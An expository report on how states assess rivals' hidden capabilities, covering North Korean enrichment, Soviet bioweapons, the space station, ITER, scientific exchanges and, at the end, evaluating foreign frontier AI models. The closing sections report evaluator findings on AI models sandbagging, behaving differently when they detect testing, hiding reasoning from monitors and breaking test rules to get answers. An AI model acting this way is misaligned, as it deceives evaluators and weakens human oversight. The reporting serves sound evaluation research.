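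The North Koreans were evidently annoyed that people had doubted them. In *Return trip to North Korea*, his slides for a talk in Washington, Hecker (2010) quotes one official's complaint that "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009". He also notes in the slides that the North Koreans had a specific message for each of his visits. In 2004 they had shown him plutonium. This time they wanted him to report that they could enrich uranium and meant to use it for electricity.

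The visit supported the first half of that message much better than the second. A hall with 2,000 centrifuges would be hard to fake, and seeing it raised the minimum estimate of North Korea's capability far above what most analysts had assumed. But Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. An official said anyone could tell from the control-room screens that the plant was making only low-enriched fuel, but the hosts had hurried the visitors past the screens before they could read anything.

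At the capacity the engineer gave, the plant could produce up to two tonnes of reactor fuel a year. If the machines were rearranged, it could instead produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least two bombs by the standard inspectors had used in Iraq. Hecker thought people or instruments stationed at the plant could easily tell which it was making, but his party had only three and a half hours at Yongbyon before lunch.

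His greatest concern was that a second plant, as large or larger, was already making bomb material elsewhere. Nothing he saw could rule that out, and the discovery of the first plant made a second more plausible.

This was a guided visit with no shared task. The nearest thing to a joint project in North Korea had been a plan for the United States and other countries to build two large power reactors at Kumho, a different site. That plan ended in 2006. Foreign engineers working at Yongbyon itself might have noticed the conversion of the fuel workshop, but a government that wanted to keep the plant secret could have built it elsewhere.

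### What gives a hidden programme away

The decisive evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who left the country. The inspectors used Pasechnik's account to decide where to go and to check what their hosts told them. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side, later reached the United States and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. Kelly sees the same pattern in Iraq, which also denied its biological weapons programme until an important defector described it. However, no government can count on having a defector, and somebody still has to check what a defector says.

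Some activities produce signals that a host cannot easily block. Seismometers in Norway detected China's October 1994 nuclear test from more than 5,000 kilometres away. Smaller explosions are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the US government released intelligence on what it says was a secret Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Connecticut Public (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there. The 1994 explosion was about three units higher in magnitude, and each unit means waves ten times larger, so its waves were roughly a thousand times as large.

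American officials estimate that the suspected Chinese nuclear test in 2020 had a yield of 10 tons if nothing muffled it. Schneider, who has argued for new American tests, says the yield could have been more than 400 tons if China set off the device in a large cavity to weaken the signal. Hecker treats the claim of a test as unconfirmed.

A country may still have to buy materials and parts for a programme that sends out no such signal. Hecker thought that only the supply of special materials and parts, such as high-strength steel and bearings, would limit how many more centrifuges North Korea could install. Tracking those purchases could expose a plant that no visitor would see, unless the country could make the parts itself.

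Scientific visitors can make evidence outside the host's control more useful by adding facts to it. After Yang put his finger on the map, American analysts knew where to point their satellites. Agnew's pieces of rock could help seismologists judge the size of later explosions, whatever Chinese scientists said about them.

Joint work adds a chance of noticing a hidden programme by accident, but only if that programme uses the same people, machines or materials as the shared project. A partner might wonder why a senior colleague had disappeared for a month, or why a laboratory suddenly needed so much electricity. In October 1994, Hu Side was in Mianyang hosting American visitors while his academy tested its new warhead principle at Lop Nur, so they did not have even that kind of clue.

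## What the space station and the ITER fusion project reveal about their partners

Rivals who build a machine together have to tell each other more than they tell most visitors, because a part that fails or doesn't fit affects every partner. They also have to keep talking for as long as the machine runs. The International Space Station has kept Americans and Russians working together for more than 25 years. Seven members, including China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, agreed in 2006 to build the ITER fusion reactor. In both projects the partners have seen each other's work in detail where their parts meet, and have learned much less about everything else.

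### Apollo–Soyuz

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a NASA history of the project, says the aim was to test a docking system and procedures that both countries could use later, such as in rescues. The engineers prepared in joint working groups, whose work could be slow. After one session in Houston, an American chairman wrote in his notes that "Translations cannot be trusted".

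In early 1974 the magazine Aviation Week, drawing on conversations with astronauts, reported that Soyuz was in some ways less capable than Mercury, the capsule Americans had flown almost 13 years before. NASA's team did not yet fully understand how the Soviet craft was controlled. That June, Soviet engineers briefed the astronauts to clear up confusion that their earlier data had caused. Ground controllers could steer a Soyuz to a docking while the cosmonauts mostly monitored its systems. The craft therefore needed less navigation equipment than a ship built to reach the Moon, which a list of the equipment on board would not have explained.

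The Soviet engineers were less forthcoming about anything outside the joint mission. In August 1974 Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the Salyut 3 space station and returned after two days. Senator William Proxmire asked NASA for a complete safety review. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, told his American counterpart, Glynn Lunney, that Soyuz 15 had tested an automatic docking system that the joint mission would not use. A Soviet general told reporters that the system was meant for uncrewed supply ships.

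This answered NASA's safety question but left out a good deal. Salyut 3 was a military station, and the Soyuz 15 crew was meant to live on it. It also carried a cannon, which Russians acknowledged only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Soyuz 16 flew that December as a rehearsal for the joint mission. The Soviet side offered to tell NASA about the launch five days ahead if NASA kept the news from the press. Lunney replied that he would rather not be told until NASA could make the information public. American stations began tracking the craft after Moscow telephoned with its position and speed, and Bushuyev later supplied detailed results on its life support and docking gear. The Americans could check the orbit but had to rely on the Soviets for most of the other results.

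Critics called the Apollo-Soyuz project a giveaway. Chris Kraft, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, replied that NASA had learned many things about the Soviet programme that it probably would not have otherwise, though he conceded that a determined effort could have uncovered some of them. According to Apollo Explorer, Kraft and his colleagues saw little risk in what they had shown the Soviets because Apollo's equipment was already out of date. They had lent the Soviets a radio, but its design was of little use to anyone who could not make the components.

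Kraft thought the main thing the Soviets could have learned was how NASA managed large programmes, and he doubted that they could apply it. This is less reassuring than he intended, because Hecker came to believe that China gained most from that kind of knowledge. Kraft had also helped to run the project he was defending.

### A station in two segments

The space station has a Russian segment and a US segment, which includes European and Japanese modules and a Canadian robot arm. Each partner looks after its own modules and has to tell the others about whatever crosses the boundary between them, such as air, data and electricity. For example, the US segment distributes power at about 120 volts and the Russian segment at 28. Engineers on both sides need to know exactly how the converters between the two behave, including how they fail, but not how the other side made its batteries.

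The partner governments wrote this principle into an agreement in 1998. A partner has to hand over technical data that both it and the recipient consider necessary for their work on the station. Partners should normally share data about interfaces and safety without restrictions, but they can mark detailed design and manufacturing data as confidential. A partner does not have to send data if doing so would break its own laws.

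NASA therefore takes a good deal on trust. Each partner certifies that its own modules are structurally sound, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). American officials said they were confident in the process at Roscosmos, the Russian space agency. They had to be fairly confident, since the station relies on Russian engines to maintain its altitude and orientation.

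### The hole in Soyuz MS-09

Air pressure in the station began to fall slowly on the night of 29 August 2018. The next day the crew traced the leak to a two-millimetre hole in a docked Soyuz, as *Rogozin Wants to Know Who Made the Hole in Soyuz MS-09* (2018) recounts. The cosmonaut Sergei Prokopyev covered the hole with tape and later plugged it with epoxy on gauze. Both agencies knew within a day where the leak was and how to stop it.

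They did not know who had made the hole, or when. A joint statement on 13 September, which Snopes quotes, put Roscosmos in charge of the investigation. The damaged compartment was due to burn up on the way back to Earth, so NASA could not examine it afterwards. During a spacewalk in December, two cosmonauts cut into the Soyuz and took samples for the Russian investigators.

A year later Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, said that his agency understood what had happened, "but we won't tell you anything", according to *Russia Says It Will Keep Source of Hole (and Air Leak)* (2019). In 2021 a Russian state news agency reported that the results had gone to law enforcement, without saying what they were. Another state agency had alleged that an American astronaut became psychologically unstable during the mission, but NASA stood by the astronaut. Gizmodo Australia grouped the story with "seemingly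 unfounded rumours".

If the hole came from a Russian factory, NASA could have learned something from it about the quality of Russian manufacturing and inspection. The dispute therefore tested whether partners learn such things when the owner would rather they didn't. Soyuz was NASA's only way of sending astronauts to the station until 2020, so NASA had a strong safety interest in knowing where the hole came from but could hardly refuse to fly on Soyuz until Rogozin explained.

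### Seven years of leaks

Roscosmos has been more open about the cracks in a short tunnel at the back of its Zvezda module, which leads to a port for Progress cargo ships. The tunnel has leaked since September 2019. Roscosmos has shared metal samples, welds and its investigation reports with NASA, and both agencies measure how fast the air escapes. This is more detailed access to a rival's hardware than most inspectors could expect.

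Even so, the two sides disagreed about the cause and the risk. When a joint safety commission met in Moscow in September 2024, the Russians blamed metal fatigue from tiny vibrations. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including stress and the properties of the material. The Americans feared that the tunnel could break apart, which the Russians considered unrealistic. Bob Cabana, who chaired the American side, said that the Russians thought continued operations were safe but "can't prove that to our satisfaction", and that NASA could not prove the opposite to the Russians. *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* adds that crews had begun closing the hatch between the segments whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel.

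By spring 2026 the specialists had narrowed the cause to either pump vibrations or a form of corrosion, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*. In March a NASA official had told Congress that the leaks had stopped, but at the start of June the station was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day. That was about 0.1 percent of the roughly one tonne it holds, and it worried NASA less than the cracks did.

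On 5 June Roscosmos prepared to cut away a bracket in the tunnel to reach a suspected leak. NASA thought the method could put more strain on the structure and ordered five of the seven crew members into a SpaceX capsule, ready to leave. Roscosmos then put off the cutting to take more measurements, and the five returned to work about two hours after the order. Roscosmos said publicly that "NASA astronauts" had moved to the capsule. *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* (2026) points out that one of the five was a Russian cosmonaut.

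The agencies still disagreed about the danger in July. In October, *Una pertinaz fuga de aire deja prácticamente fuera de servicio* (Wicho, 2026) relayed a report by the space journalist Anatoly Zak that the partners had decided to stop moving cargo through the tunnel. Progress ships would unload at another port, then move to the rear one to transfer fuel and raise the station's orbit with the hatches shut. There was no official announcement at that point. If Zak is right, the partners have found a way to avoid the risk without agreeing how large it is.

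British scientists could settle the argument over the T-3 tokamak's temperature by measuring it with a laser, but no instrument can show when the space station's cracked tunnel will fail. American and Russian engineers could therefore share the same samples and leak rates and still disagree, in good faith, about what to expect. NASA learned something from the dispute about how Russian engineers weigh evidence and risk, which is useful for working with them, but a 26-year-old tunnel is weak evidence of what Russia can build now.

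### ITER's components

The European Union pays about 45 percent of ITER's building cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 percent each. They contribute largely in kind, by ordering components from their own companies and shipping them to France. All of them wanted their industries to learn how to make the difficult parts, so they divided the work in a way no ordinary builder would choose. Six members made superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and Europe and Japan wound it into coils.

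The 2006 agreement also lets members use know-how from the project, free of charge, in their publicly funded fusion research. They keep more control over what they knew beforehand. If a component depends on a company's existing trade secrets, the company's government has to try to arrange a paid licence or a supply of the finished parts, but the company does not have to publish its methods.

How much the partners see also varies with the type of order. For some components, ITER's central staff provide complete drawings, so the finished part tests only whether the maker can follow them. For others, the staff specify what the part has to do and the member designs it, which tests more of the member's skill but can show the partners less of its method.

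The partners could compare their magnet cables unusually fairly, because samples from different countries went to the same test laboratory in Switzerland. Around 2011, Japanese samples for the central magnet lost performance as the testers repeatedly applied and removed the load. The makers themselves learned of this weakness only from the tests. Engineers solved the problem by twisting the strands more tightly.

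Engineers discovered some defects only after delivery. South Korea is making four of the nine steel sectors that form the reactor's vacuum vessel, and Europe the other five. The first Korean sector arrived in 2020. Engineers found that the edges where sectors are welded together deviated too far from the specified dimensions. They also found cracks in cooling pipes on the Korean-made thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat. In 2023 they lifted out a section of the reactor for repair, a year after installing it.

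Mistakes found in Korean parts do not show that Korean industry is worse than European industry. Europe's first sector did not arrive until October 2024, four years after Korea's, and the company that delivers first is also the first to have its mistakes found. Delays are even harder to interpret, and an analyst who treated every late component as a sign of weak industry would misjudge nearly all the members. In 2008 the US Congress cut almost all of that year's money for ITER, which held up American work for reasons unrelated to engineering. The pandemic and design changes delayed other parts. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first experiments with the full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, to 2039.

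Russia kept working on ITER after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That November, a ship left St Petersburg with a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres across and about 200 tonnes, which reached the ITER site in February 2023. The delivery proved that Russia could make a very large superconducting magnet. But Russia had done most of the work before the invasion, so the delivery was weak evidence of how its industry was coping with sanctions.

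### China's own reactors

Two ITER jobs have given outsiders reliable evidence of Chinese engineering skill. The Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei built one of the heaviest ring magnets under a contract with Europe and delivered it in 2020. In 2019 a consortium led by a Chinese nuclear engineering company won a contract to assemble part of the reactor, which also gave Chinese engineers practice in putting together other members' components.

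The Hefei institute also works on China's national reactors. In January 2025 its EAST tokamak held a hot plasma for 1,066 seconds. A successor called BEST is under construction nearby. It is due to be completed in 2027 and is meant to burn deuterium and tritium years before ITER does. Anyone who had followed work on the ring magnet closely had good reason to think the institute could build such a machine. ITER's rules do not require China to disclose whether it is building one, how much it is spending or when it expects to finish. Outsiders know about BEST mostly because Chinese scientists talk about it.

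China's partners in ITER knew less about a project at Mianyang, where China's weapons academy has its headquarters. In January 2025 Reuters reported that satellite photographs showed what analysts took to be a large laser fusion centre there. Its experiment hall appeared to be about 50 percent bigger than the one at the main American laser fusion facility, which the United States uses partly to maintain its nuclear weapons without nuclear tests. ITER uses magnets instead of lasers, and nobody working on it had any reason to visit Mianyang.

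### Deep but narrow

Both projects give partners deep knowledge of particular components. NASA has handled Russian metal, and ITER's engineers have measured the edges of Korean steel to within millimetres. The evidence is hard to fake, because a magnet has to work and a leak lowers the pressure for everyone. But the owner usually controls the explanation, as Rogozin did with the hole.

The projects cover little of what a partner can do, and their small size is only part of the reason. In November 2021 the Russian military destroyed an old satellite with a missile, without warning the United States. The debris forced the station's crew, including two cosmonauts, to shelter in their capsules. NASA had worked closely with Roscosmos on the station for two decades, but that gave it no view of the Russian armed forces, and Roscosmos itself may not have known about the test.

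The two projects carry different risks of leakage. The station's partners can keep most of their methods to themselves because they exchange finished modules and descriptions of interfaces. ITER spreads know-how on purpose, so a member that pays 9 percent of the cost can use what the whole project generates. That is a good bargain for China, which has an ambitious programme at home. But the other members accepted these terms in a field where they wanted everyone to make progress, and weapons laboratories could not accept similar terms.

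### Why the partnerships lasted

Work on the station and ITER continued after the 2014 break that ended joint projects between American and Russian weapons laboratories. The obvious explanation is mutual dependence. The laboratories could each carry on with their own work when they stopped meeting, but the station needs Russian engines, and its Russian segment uses American electricity. Operating the station also requires at least one person aboard from each country's space agency. In July 2026 Russia agreed to keep it running until 2030 and to keep exchanging seats on crew flights, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

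Apollo–Soyuz supports this explanation. It involved the same two countries in the same field, but neither side needed the other once the craft had separated. American attitudes to the Soviet Union hardened within months over Angola, and the two countries' spacecraft did not dock again for twenty years. However, American scientists kept sending biological experiments into orbit on Soviet satellites, although neither country depended on them. Low-cost work on subjects that worry nobody can continue even when neither country depends on it, so part of the difference between the station and the laboratories may be that the laboratories handle secret work.

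ITER's members also depend less on each other. If Russia had left in 2022, the others could have made its remaining parts themselves, though this would have delayed the project further. The 2006 agreement gives members another reason to stay. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, so Russia would have had to keep paying for a machine it could no longer use.

Needing a partner keeps the contact going but can make insisting on answers harder. In 2021 the NASA Office of Inspector General advised NASA to identify and reduce the risks from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partly accepted the advice, and President Biden announced the extension that year. If NASA had been able to run the station without the Russian segment, it could have made better answers about the tunnel a condition of staying.

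The other partners' dependence on Russia will not last. SpaceX's capsules have already ended NASA's reliance on Soyuz for transport, and the company is building a craft to push the station out of orbit in 2031. ITER's other members will need Russia less as the last Russian components arrive. Both partnerships will then depend on what their members still want from each other.

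## What academic exchanges reveal about a rival's science

The space station and ITER gave their partners close knowledge of a few pieces of equipment. Academic exchanges instead send scientists from many fields to spend a few weeks or months among a rival's researchers, and few stay long enough to know one laboratory well. If their impressions can be combined, they should describe a country's science as a whole better than a few close joint projects could. American experience with the Soviet Union and China suggests that they do, but only for the science the host leaves open to visitors.

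### Thirty scientists a year

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a general agreement on exchanges in January 1958. It covered scientists at the Soviet side's request, and the two countries' academies of sciences started their own programme in 1959. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), early visits lasted up to several weeks, and stays of up to a year became common in the late 1960s. In the mid-1970s each side sent scientists for 167 person-months a year, equivalent to 14 people abroad full-time. Philip Handler, president of the US academy, told the Helsinki Commission (1980), an American body that monitors human rights in Europe, that the figure had fallen to about 100 person-months, or some 30 people each way, by January 1980.

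This was a tiny and far from random sample of Soviet science. Handler explained that the Americans were volunteers, whereas Soviet officials approved every traveller and ordered Soviet scientists to act as hosts. Both governments also used visas to control who went where. The United States sometimes refused visas to Soviet scientists whom Americans wanted to host. Those Americans objected that the United States would clearly gain from the visits, because their own work was already in print while the Soviet work was largely unknown.

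Some institutes were off limits. During the programme's first three decades, no American scientists got into the two cities where the Soviet Union designed its warheads. Travel in the other direction was freer. In a 1982 letter, since released by the CIA, the Pentagon complained that some of the Soviet visitors to American universities came from closed military institutes.

*Aspects of Sharing Science and Technology* (Graham, 1974) reports that the American and Soviet governments signed eight further agreements on science and technology in 1972 and 1973 as part of détente, without giving them specific content. About 150 scientists took part in working groups in 1973 alone. But three years after the main agreement, only one American had begun research in the Soviet Union under it, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976). Counting meetings would therefore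 have suggested that contact had multiplied, although hardly any more Americans were watching Soviet scientists at work.

The academies' programme lasted longer than the American weapons laboratories' joint projects with China, which survived for about two years. Byrnes writes that in the summer of 1960, while a Soviet court was trying the American spy-plane pilot Francis Powers, Moscow expelled six Western exchange participants and the Soviet academy postponed American visits. After the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky in January 1980, the US academy suspended joint workshops until 1985 but let individual visits continue. Budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for those visits, affected them more than politics did, and they fell to 50 person-months a year in the early 1980s.

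### What Americans learned about Soviet science

In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed the academies' programme. The aims it listed included constantly monitoring Soviet scientific capabilities and how Moscow divided its resources between fields. After surveying more than 100 American participants, the panel concluded that the United States had gained a good deal scientifically, but that less tangible benefits, such as keeping up with Soviet science, were even more valuable. It thought the Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, and expected the balance to even out. The panel was not very worried about leakage, because the programme dealt with basic research. The Corson panel took a similar view of open science five years later.

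The review is the most direct evidence that broad contact improved American knowledge of Soviet science, but it is evidence of what participants thought, and a survey could not show whether their impressions were right. Participants had volunteered to spend months in the Soviet Union and were likely to feel the time was well spent. The panel was also judging the programme of the academy that had appointed it.

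American intelligence agencies kept separate accounts of the exchanges. In February 1956 they set up a committee to get as much intelligence as possible from visiting delegations, according to the CIA's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958). In the CIA's *Evaluation of East West Exchange Program*, officials asked each agency to record, for every exchange that interested it, what it had learned, which gaps this filled, what the Soviets had gained and which side had gained more. This is close to the net assessment that the Jeremiah panel later wanted for contacts between weapons laboratories.

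In the early 1960s, McGrath reported in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that the Soviet Union might have made a small net gain from scientific exchanges. The exception was atomic energy, where the agencies judged that carefully negotiated exchanges had favoured the United States. McGrath still defended the programme because it had helped to open Soviet territory to more than 35,000 American tourists in four years, while only 1,200 Soviet tourists had visited the United States. He counted this access as an intelligence advantage.

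The atomic energy exception is evidence against broad exchanges, since the carefully negotiated ones yielded the most. But atomic energy is only one field, and Soviet nuclear scientists may have had more to teach than Soviet scientists in other fields.

The agencies could also learn from visits that never took place. In 1962 the head of the Soviet academy's computing centre pressed New York University to take two Soviets for two months. A student asked to attend a computer conference in Los Angeles, a researcher from Yerevan wanted to study computing in Illinois, and a Soviet delegation asked IBM directly for a visit. An economist with links to Soviet intelligence proposed a long tour of places that used computers for planning. American officials decided that the requests were all part of one effort, and refused, delayed or cut back every one. Meanwhile, Soviet negotiators had declined to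 include automation specialists in the official exchange. The Soviets evidently wanted to see American computing but were reluctant to show their own, which suggests that they felt behind.

Americans generally rated Soviet research as good and Soviet industry as slow to use it. In its 1982 letter, the Pentagon called Soviet basic research "on the whole excellent" and said the weakness lay in putting technology into production. It is hard to know how much of this assessment came from visits, because Americans also read Soviet journals. The strong designs and weaker instruments that Americans found at Sarov after 1991 fit the assessment fairly well, but they came from one field of physics at one privileged institute.

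A fuller test would compare American ratings from the 1980s of, say, Soviet mathematics, genetics and computing with what the same scientists did once they could travel and publish freely. Historians would have to allow for the collapse of Russian research budgets in the 1990s, which could make an accurate rating look too generous.

### Delegations to and from China

The United States and China had almost no scientific contact at the start of the 1970s. Their libraries had exchanged publications until 1967, when the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent campaign against supposed class enemies, ended even that. Millwood's *An "Exceedingly Delicate Undertaking"* describes how contact resumed after Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972. A committee housed at the US academy arranged the main programme. Each year from 1973 to 1977, China sent five to seven delegations and received four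 to six. China Focus counts 572 researchers in 57 delegations, or about ten in each. It adds that roughly three-quarters of the American scientists who went to China in those years travelled outside the programme.

The official trips lasted four weeks at most. China banned visitors from doing fieldwork or gathering data, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, turned down Americans who wanted to study Chinese society. Each side could choose its own members, so from 1973 the American committee got around these limits by insisting on sending two China specialists with every delegation, officially as interpreters. The specialists could understand conversations without relying on the hosts' interpreters, and were better able to notice when a scene had been staged for them.

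In 1974 China objected to one of these escorts, a Princeton historian who had worked for American intelligence in the 1940s, and in 1976 it objected to two who had travelled with a group of wheat experts. Both times the committee kept its escorts. Sending escorts was a simple defence against selective display because it required no extra access from the host.

After returning, the delegations published detailed reports on fields such as solid-state physics, astronomy and nuclear science. Zuoyue Wang, in *U.S.-China scientific exchange* (1999), notes that some American scientists dismissed the early trips as "scientific tourism". But visitors could still see serious problems in Chinese universities, which had admitted no new students from 1966 to about 1970. When the universities reopened, they chose students on the recommendation of local party leaders and taught practical skills at the expense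 of theory. Many foreign visitors questioned this imbalance, and the Chinese American physicist Chen Ning Yang raised it with Zhou in 1971.

Breadth was an advantage here because the weakness ran through the whole system, and a team working for a year at one good institute might have taken its problems for local ones. A country that keeps its laboratories closed may be hiding weakness as well as strength. Zhou had wanted time to prepare before foreign scientists came, partly because most research had stopped and there was little to show them.

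The Americans did less well at finding out whom they were meeting. In July 1978 Yang Fujia, the Shanghai physicist who later opened China's weapons sites to American visitors, visited Los Alamos with a delegation and gave a talk on the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. His connection with the weapons programme was not well known even in China. The following January, at a dinner in Washington, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos told a Chinese guest named K. C. Wang that he was interested in "defense science". Hecker writes that Agnew did not know this was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

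Some other leading bomb scientists had moved into high-energy physics, an open field in which Americans were keen to help. Visitors who assessed these scientists' ability were therefore unknowingly assessing the talent that had been available for weapons work. They could use that assessment only once they learned who their hosts were.

Academic exchanges between the United States and China tripled in 1978, as China's new leaders turned to foreign science to modernise the country, and rose sharply again after the two governments signed a science agreement in January 1979.

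### Fewer joint papers

That growth reversed after 2017, and by 2024 joint American and Chinese publications had fallen by nearly a fifth, according to Simon and Wagner's 2025 paper for the Quincy Institute. Over the same years, American papers with European Union partners rose by 21 percent and those with Indian partners nearly doubled, so the Americans had not lost interest in working with foreigners. The changes also varied by subject.

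| Topic | Change in joint US–China papers over ten years |
|---|---|
| Genetic associations and epidemiology | +78% |
| Geophysics and gravity measurements | +43% |
| Advanced neural networks | −54% |
| Advanced wireless communication | −54% |
| Water treatment by advanced oxidation | −46% |
| Urban transport | −46% |

Simon and Wagner see a deliberate retreat from sensitive subjects, which also reflects China's industrial priorities. Neural networks and wireless fit this explanation well, but water treatment is an odd subject for either government to guard, and researchers sometimes drop a topic because it no longer interests them. If Simon and Wagner are right, the United States is losing its ability to judge Chinese work in the fields where it most needs to.

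Americans can also learn about Chinese science by reading published papers, as Simon and Wagner do. Their evidence for China's rise is that it produced 27 percent of the world's scientific articles in 2024 and had overtaken the United States in the most highly cited 1 percent. Neither finding required a visit to a Chinese laboratory. Los Alamos had likewise formed a high opinion of Soviet work on shock waves from journals. The move towards Chinese-language journals makes reading slower, but a government can pay for translation. Joint papers never covered most of Chinese science, and the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from over 35 percent in 2000 to under 18 percent in 2023.

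In ordinary times, outsiders can judge a rival's open science fairly well from its published papers and citation counts, without an exchange. This method fails when a country stops publishing or sending its journals abroad, as China did during the Cultural Revolution, and it is weaker when papers leave out what makes the work succeed. Citation counts also measure how much attention a result gets, and scientists can cite a result for years without trying to repeat it.

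### What a visitor can add to the papers

Papers mostly report what worked, but some of the most useful details concern failures, such as how many attempts a result took and which approaches the group gave up. Klaus Biermann, an MIT chemist, told The Harvard Crimson (1980) during a visit by Soviet scientists that talking "always gets more details across" than reading. Checkhov, for example, admitted that the sapphire he lent to Glasgow was worse than he had said, an admission no journal would have printed.

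A country's students give a clue to what it will be able to do in ten years. A visitor to a Chinese university in 1972 could see that it had missed several years of students. Since then, American professors have been able to judge Chinese students over several years in their own laboratories. That source is shrinking too. The number of new Chinese graduate students in sensitive technical fields fell from over 30,000 a year in the early 2010s to under 20,000 by 2023. Those who come are not a representative sample, however, because American universities learn nothing about brilliant students who never apply.

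Visitors can see whether equipment works and how much of it there is. Simon and Wagner think joint earthquake research has given Americans some insight into how well China collects data. But visitors can draw the wrong conclusions if they give equipment too much weight, as John Hopkins may have done at China's nuclear test site in 1990.

Morale is harder still to read. At a meeting in Beijing in 1973, the American chemist Glenn Seaborg saw how pleased Chinese scientists were to be in a room with Zhou and their foreign colleagues. He did not learn until he returned in 1978 that Qian Sanqiang, one of the architects of China's nuclear weapons, had got into trouble with Mao's radical followers for receiving him warmly. Even the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted tighter control of Soviet exchanges, thought American specialists should get "a taste of Soviet reality", though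 one visit may give no more than that.

Academic exchanges do not reveal secret research. The two academies exchanged scientists throughout the years of Biopreparat's secret weapons work, yet it took a defector to expose it. More visits to open institutes would not have revealed the program and could even have misled visitors, because when a government moves its best people into secret work, visitors judge its science by those who remain.

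Companies also have good reason not to publish methods they profit from or show them to visiting professors. The State Department was protecting that kind of knowledge when it kept the Soviet delegation out of IBM. Where companies do the most advanced work in a field, university visits and joint papers are likely to make a country look less capable than it is.

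## What would show a rival's real capability in frontier AI

Companies build the strongest AI models, so outsiders have to look beyond universities for evidence. They can use a rival's products, download its models if it publishes them, and study satellite photographs of its data centres. But the rival may have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders usually learn of these late or never.

### The parts of AI capability

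A laboratory needs model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), enough computing power to train and run models, data, training methods and skilled staff. How much a model can do in practice also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that draw out its best work. The table shows what an observer could learn about each of these. Its inspection column describes what an agreement might allow, since no treaty yet gives a government the right to inspect a rival's AI laboratories.

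| Part | Using the product | Published weights | Formal inspection | Co-located work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Everything needed to run and retrain the model | Whether a copy matches a declared one | Results from models the host chooses |
| Computing power | Rough clues from speed and price | The model's size | How many chips there are, and perhaps their use | How long staff wait for machines |
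| Data | What the model knows about, and up to what date | Little more | Whatever the host must list | Which data the staff find scarce |
| Training methods | Very little | The model's design, but little about its training | Little, unless inspectors may read code | Possibly a great deal |
| Elicitation | What outsiders can get from the model | The same, with retraining | Written test procedures | The host's techniques in use |
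| Staff skill | Finished results | Finished results | Answers in interviews | How people plan and correct mistakes |
| Unreleased models | Nothing | Nothing | Models the host declares or inspectors find | Models the host shows, and hints of others |

Published weights have no close equivalent in the nuclear cases. Anyone can test the rival's finished model, but the release does not include the means of training it.

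Inspection looks most promising for computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, recording the hours used and the type of work. The paper concedes that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argues that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Such a log would show how much computing power a company used to improve its models, but not how good the models had become.

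### Why a test score is usually a floor

An honest success shows that a model can solve a problem, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of it. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the model's instructions, the software around it and the amount of text it may process.

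A rival's capability also depends on how many attempts it can make. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), so rivals who relied on the average score would underestimate the risk.

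A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to do badly whenever a prompt looks like a test, much as a host can show visitors only modest work. The law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), reports that by December 2025 UK AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had found no evidence that they did so unprompted. That month UK AISI also published a trial of ten detection methods, in which one team prepared the models and a second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

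A related problem is that a model may behave differently than it does in ordinary use if it picks up signs that it is being tested. Testers used to get some warning of this from the reasoning that models wrote out as they worked. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The institute is concerned with overseeing AI agents, but the same change makes it harder to notice when a rival's model performs below its real capability in a test.

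Scores can also be too high. UK AISI gave five leading American models hacking tests with rules about what they could do, and all five sometimes broke the rules to reach the answer, in roughly 8 to 14 percent of runs (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Some searched the web for solutions. A model may also have seen a public test's questions during training. A score therefore reliably shows the minimum a model can do only if the testers have kept the questions private and checked how the model got its answers.

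### How governments test rival models

How capable a model appears depends heavily on the questions used to test it. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

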